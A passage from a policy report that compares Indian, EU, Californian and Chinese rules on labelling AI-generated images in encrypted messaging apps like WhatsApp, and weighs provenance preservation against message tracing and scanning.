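| Who must show a label? | The same services, plus large social media services | People and organisations that make deepfakes professionally | AI providers must offer one, and large platforms must display provenance data | AI services and content platforms |
| Do the rules cover encrypted private chats? | Unclear | They put no duty on the messaging service | Unclear | They don't mention them |

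### India's rules could be read either way

The *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), set out the current duties. They apply to "synthetically generated information", meaning computer-made or computer-altered pictures, sound or video that show a person or event convincingly enough to seem real. The politician picture fits this definition, but a cartoon on a birthday card doesn't. Routine editing and compression don't count if they leave the meaning unchanged. AI-written text is also outside the rules, according to Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content*, so the words "caught taking a bribe" would need no label.

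The first set of duties falls on "intermediaries", a legal term for services that handle other people's information. Lakra (2026), in *Further on the Road to Control*, counts messaging services among them. An intermediary whose service may help people create, transmit or share synthetic media has to:

- use technical measures to stop users from making or sharing unlawful synthetic media, including deceptive fakes of real people
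- put a prominent label on lawful synthetic media, and embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier where technically feasible
- avoid enabling anyone to change or remove the label or metadata.

A second set of rules applies to social media services with at least five million registered users in India. Before a user displays, uploads or publishes content, the service must ask the user whether it is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label the content if it is synthetic.

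There is a good argument that neither set was meant for private chats. When MeitY published its draft in October 2025, it said the rules applied only to publicly available content, according to MediaNews4U. In *Proposed Rules for AI Generated Content Amid Deepfake Concerns*, Nishith Desai Associates also read the draft's marking duty as covering only media made with a service's own tools.

But the final rules don't contain the limit to public content. They also add "transmission, sharing", which is what a messaging app does, to the activities that trigger the first set of duties. The draft that Courtbook (2025) reproduced didn't include those words. The law firm CK Juris, in *India's Draft It Rules 2025* (2025), had already named WhatsApp among the large platforms that the draft would cover. The woman's client also literally uploads the picture, although the server receives only an encrypted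 file.

The narrower reading seems better for pictures that people bring into WhatsApp from elsewhere. The required metadata must identify the service that created or altered the picture, which makes sense for an image generator but not for an app that delivers the result. The explanation attached to the second set also refers to synthetic media being "published". When the government wanted to reach private messaging in 2021, it wrote a rule specifically for services "primarily in the nature of messaging". But the wording is unclear, and a court could reject this argument.

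Pictures made inside WhatsApp are a harder case. The app lets users generate images with Meta AI, so for those images it is plainly helping people create synthetic media. If someone saves one and sends it to another chat in photo mode, and the client discards the metadata, it is unclear whether WhatsApp has enabled the removal. MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, a set of answers to common questions, gives an "export without metadata" option as an example of something a service shouldn't offer. Photo mode has the same effect, though users don't choose it for that reason.

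Those answers aren't legally binding, but they could become so. Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported on 22 August that MeitY might soon bring in a proposed rule requiring services to follow its clarifications, advisories and guidelines. Under that rule, the ministry could extend the labelling duties to private chats by publishing a clarification, without amending the rules.

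Another proposal, from April 2026, would require a label to stay visible for as long as a synthetic video or picture is displayed, according to Chambers' *India Tightens Oversight on AI Generated Content Under IT Rules*. Generators could comply by drawing the label into every frame, which would help people in private chats. But a notice that the platform displays over the video would also comply, and saved copies would not include it.

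Even the duty on AI generators may not cover a person who runs a downloaded model at home, because that person may not be using a service. According to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), the government told Parliament in July 2026 that whether an AI service counts as an intermediary depends on what the service does.

### What the government asked of Meta

Services that break the Indian rules can lose "safe harbour", the protection from liability for users' posts that section 79 of the Information Technology Act normally gives them. In August 2026 the government threatened Meta with the loss of this protection.

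The dispute began with Facebook and Instagram. Officials questioned Meta for two days and then held technical talks about deepfakes, child sexual abuse material, bots and unlabelled AI content, according to Free Press Journal's *Govt-Meta Talks*. *Centre directs Meta to curb deepfakes* (Singh, 2026) cites a temporary restriction on a video posted by Prime Minister Narendra Modi as part of the background.

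Reports disagree on what the government asked Meta to do. Singh writes that officials asked for changes to Meta's algorithms to slow the spread of propaganda and manipulated media. Three days later, Prokerala's *Govt asks Meta to align content policies with Indian laws* (2026) reported that the government had not sought an overhaul of the algorithms. It described narrower requests: human review of suspected deepfakes, no automatic deepfake verdicts on prominent verified accounts, and measures to stop removed deepfakes from being uploaded again. On 18 August, the Hindi-language news site Patrika reported the safe-harbour warning in *Meta को सरकार की दो टूक* (2026) and listed identifying and labelling AI content among the issues.

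According to Prokerala's *Govt asks Meta to curb deepfakes and harmful AI-generated content* (2026), government officials were asking whether a company whose systems decide "what is shown to whom" is still an intermediary or has become a publisher. This legal argument fits a public feed much better than the family's WhatsApp group, where the woman decides who sees the picture.

The request about repeat uploads would be the most troublesome to apply to encrypted chats, because it would require the blocking design described earlier, which a government could also use to block a protest photo. The published accounts don't show the government asking for this on WhatsApp, but WhatsApp has the same owner and the rules make no clear exception for it.

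### The EU leaves the messenger alone

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark synthetic pictures, sound, video and text in a machine-readable way. "Deployers", who use AI under their own authority, must clearly disclose that a deepfake is artificial by the time a person first sees or hears it. The disclosure requirements are lighter for evidently artistic or satirical work.

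Under the Act, somebody who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer. If a campaign worker made the politician picture for work, the campaign would have to disclose that it was AI-generated. The woman who saved it and sent it to her family has no such duty, and neither does WhatsApp for delivering it. WhatsApp's owner does have a provider's duties for pictures that its own AI tools create.

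Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not expressly require anyone who passes on AI-generated media to keep its mark, so a messaging app that compresses an image and discards its manifest does not breach the article. The Act does require AI providers to make their marks robust as far as technically feasible, which favours watermarks over manifests alone. The European Commission's guidelines can explain Article 50 but can't add duties to it. The code of practice is voluntary and addresses those who make or use AI systems.

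A separate law, the Digital Services Act, covers the platforms where people encounter media. It requires very large platforms to reduce serious risks, and lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one possible measure. The Commission designated WhatsApp as a very large platform in January 2026, but only because of Channels, its public broadcasting feature. The designation excludes private messaging because the sender chooses a limited group of recipients.

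These rules leave the brother with little protection. The law can require the generator to mark the media and encourage a label on a public channel, yet require nothing when the woman's phone deletes the mark.

### California bans stripping, but perhaps not in chats

California comes closest to a law about preservation. Its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, requires large AI providers to embed provenance information in the pictures, video and audio their systems make, offer users a visible label, and supply a free detection tool. A later law, AB 853, moved the starting date from January to August 2026 and added duties for others. From 1 January 2027, a large online platform must:

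1. detect whether content it distributes has provenance data that meets a widely adopted standard
2. tell users when that data reliably shows that AI made or substantially altered the content, or that a camera captured it
3. let users inspect the data
4. avoid knowingly stripping the data or its digital signature, as far as technically feasible.

The definition of a large online platform includes a "mass messaging platform" with more than two million monthly users, but the law doesn't define "mass messaging". It could mean any messaging service with many users, which would include WhatsApp's private chats, or only a service for broadcasting to many people at once, such as WhatsApp Channels or public channels on Telegram. The definition begins with "public-facing", which supports the second reading if it applies to every type of platform listed. But the definition also describes these platforms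 as distributing content to people who didn't help create it, and private chats do that too.

If the first reading is right, WhatsApp's photo mode would be hard to defend. WhatsApp has known for years that its client removes metadata, so it would be hard to argue that it does so unknowingly. It also could not easily argue that preserving the data is infeasible, because its document mode does it.

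A client could avoid stripping the manifest by copying the old one into the compressed picture, but this could make things worse because it would cause the false warnings described earlier. A regulator should therefore check whether the recipient's app can still use the data, not just whether it is present.

The law's ban protects "system provenance data", which describes the tool or the content's authenticity and can't reasonably be tied to a particular user. An app can still delete information that identifies someone, so the short record proposed earlier, which contains no personal details, would fit the law well.

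### China expects platforms to look

China's labelling measures require AI services to put visible labels on content that could mislead people, and to write hidden labels into file metadata. Services that distribute content then check what users publish, and the label depends on what they find:

- If the metadata says that AI made the file, the platform labels it as AI-generated.
- If there is no such metadata but the user declares AI use, the platform says it may be AI-generated.
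- If there is neither, but the platform detects signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI.

Users must declare AI content when they publish it. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the labels, or supply tools for doing so. Automatic compression that happens to remove metadata probably isn't malicious, so this ban may protect labels in chats less than California's does.

The measures don't mention end-to-end encryption. Their wording about publishing fits public posts, but it is unclear how far they apply to one-to-one messages. The question has been less pressing in China because the dominant messaging app, WeChat, isn't end-to-end encrypted, so its servers could run all three checks. An encrypted app could run the first two on users' phones. The third would require detection software on the phones, and such software produces false alarms.

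### WhatsApp's new label is for Channels

In August 2026, WhatsApp began testing an AI label for Channels, but not for private chats. Channels let administrators send updates to any number of followers, who can't reply as they would in a group. When WhatsApp launched Channels in 2023, it said they would not be end-to-end encrypted by default because they were meant for a wide audience. WhatsApp's servers can therefore examine a picture posted in a channel, but not the same picture sent in a private chat, which is end-to-end encrypted.

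To label an update, a channel administrator presses and holds it and chooses "Add AI content label", according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out AI content label for channels on Android* (2026). Followers then see "AI content" in the corner of the message without opening a menu. The administrator can't remove the label. WhatsApp may also detect AI-made media and add the label itself.

The label relies mainly on users to declare AI media honestly. An administrator who wants people to believe the politician picture has good reason not to declare it, and automatic detection will catch only some undeclared media. WhatsApp's definition is also very broad. It covers anything made or edited with AI tools, even for small refinements, so a real photograph with slightly improved lighting could get the same label as a fabricated picture of a bribe. India's rules, by contrast, exclude routine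 editing that doesn't change what a picture means.

At the end of August, WhatsApp's AI content label for channels was reaching some beta testers on Android and iPhones. Certain administrators saw a banner saying that their country required them to label AI content, but WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp launches AI content label for channels on iOS* (2026) notes that WhatsApp hadn't said which countries. The feature's declaration, automatic checks and label resemble India's rule for large platforms, though the EU's duty on deployers also started that month.

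Nobody seems to have reported whether the label stays attached when a follower forwards an update into a private chat. WhatsApp could easily keep it, because forwarded channel updates already carry a link to the channel they came from. The app could put the AI label in the same encrypted message as the update, much as it does with the forwarding score. A follower with the beta version could check this by forwarding a labelled update to a friend.

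Even a label that survived forwarding would disappear when someone saved the picture and sent it again.

### India's older rule on tracing messages

Labels identify the tool that made a picture, but India also has a rule about identifying people. Since 2021, Rule 4(2) has required large messaging services to be able to identify the "first originator" of a message when a court or an authorised government body orders it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says the rule applies to WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal and iMessage, or to any service with more than five million registered users in India.

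The government defends the rule by pointing to its limits. In a statement to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament, it listed the permitted grounds for an order, which include national security, public order, rape and child sexual abuse material. The rule forbids an order when a less intrusive method would work, and it doesn't require a service to hand over the contents of messages. The government also argues that privacy is a fundamental right but not an absolute one. Police do need a way to trace messages. After a rumour on WhatsApp leads to a lynching, they may have the phone of someone who received it but no way to find out who started it.

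WhatsApp sued the Indian government in the Delhi High Court in May 2021. Its central claim, as reported in IAPP's *WhatsApp sues Indian government over IT rules*, is that tracing would be equivalent to keeping a fingerprint of every message sent. A service can't know in advance which message a court will ask about, so it has to prepare to trace them all. WhatsApp's lawyer told the court in 2024 that the company would leave India if it had to break encryption. Amnesty International (2026) listed the case as still pending in April 2026.

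WhatsApp is right that tracing requires a record for every message, though that record doesn't have to be readable. In the traceback schemes described earlier, the server stores only random-looking codes until somebody reports a message. But it stores them for everyone, including journalists' sources and people who never commit a crime, and once a message is reported, a single recipient's phone is enough to reveal the forwarding chain. "Public order" is also a broad purpose. A government embarrassed by a genuine photo of a bribe could claim that the photo threatened public order.

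Tracing is an even worse way to learn where media came from, because if the first originator is abroad, the first person in India to send the message counts as the originator under the rule. If the woman lives in India and saved the picture of the politician from a foreign website, she could count as its originator.

The 2026 amendments link tracing to labelling. Under them, references to unlawful "information" in several older rules, including the tracing rule, also cover synthetic media. The amendments also require a unique identifier in AI-made files. The identifier is supposed to point to the service that made the file, but if it is different for every file and the service keeps records, it could also lead to the user's account. Someone who forwards a labelled file could therefore be passing on information that could identify its creator. The rules include a warning to users that a service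 may disclose an offender's identity to a victim where the law allows.

### Preserving labels does not require reading messages

The word "labelling" covers duties with very different consequences for encrypted chats:

| Duty | What the client would do | Would it require surveillance? |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve an AI mark | Carry the record through compression | No |
| Show a label | Read the record after decryption | No |
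| Ask the sender about AI | Send the answer inside the encrypted message | No |
| Verify the sender's answer | Run an on-device check | Not if the result stays in the chat |
| Block unlawful fakes | Judge or match every picture before sending | It would require scanning, even if the app reported nothing |
| Identify the first sender | Help the service keep a tracing record | Yes, of every message |

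A law can therefore require services to preserve labels without requiring them to inspect messages in the way that worries privacy groups. The technical problems discussed earlier concern forged labels and identifiable keys more than access to messages.

A regulator wouldn't need to see anybody's chats to enforce the duty either. It could send a few hundred signed pictures between its own phones, forward them, save and resend them, and count how many arrived with usable labels. Repeating the test after major updates would show whether an app had stopped complying. Checking whether an app has caught enough deepfakes would be much harder, and would tempt the regulator to ask for reports from users' devices.

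Requiring companies to verify labels could turn a harmless duty into a dangerous one. An on-device check can stay private, but if the law penalises a company whenever unlabelled AI media gets through, the company has a reason to collect results from phones to prove that it tried, and then to block anything doubtful. Applying all of India's rules to private chats would create this pressure, because they combine labelling with a duty to prevent unlawful synthetic media. The same amendments also strengthened an older duty on large platforms, which only had to try to use automated tools against sexual abuse material and previously removed content, and now must use them.

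A safer law would treat these duties separately. It could require messaging apps to keep and display information about AI tools, let users remove personal details, and state that nothing in the law requires scanning, reporting or tracing. California's ban on stripping provenance data covers much of the first duty and begins to address the removal of personal details, but it doesn't clearly apply to private chats. India's rules may apply to private chats, but they don't rule out scanning, reporting or tracing, and that is the provision that would protect encryption.
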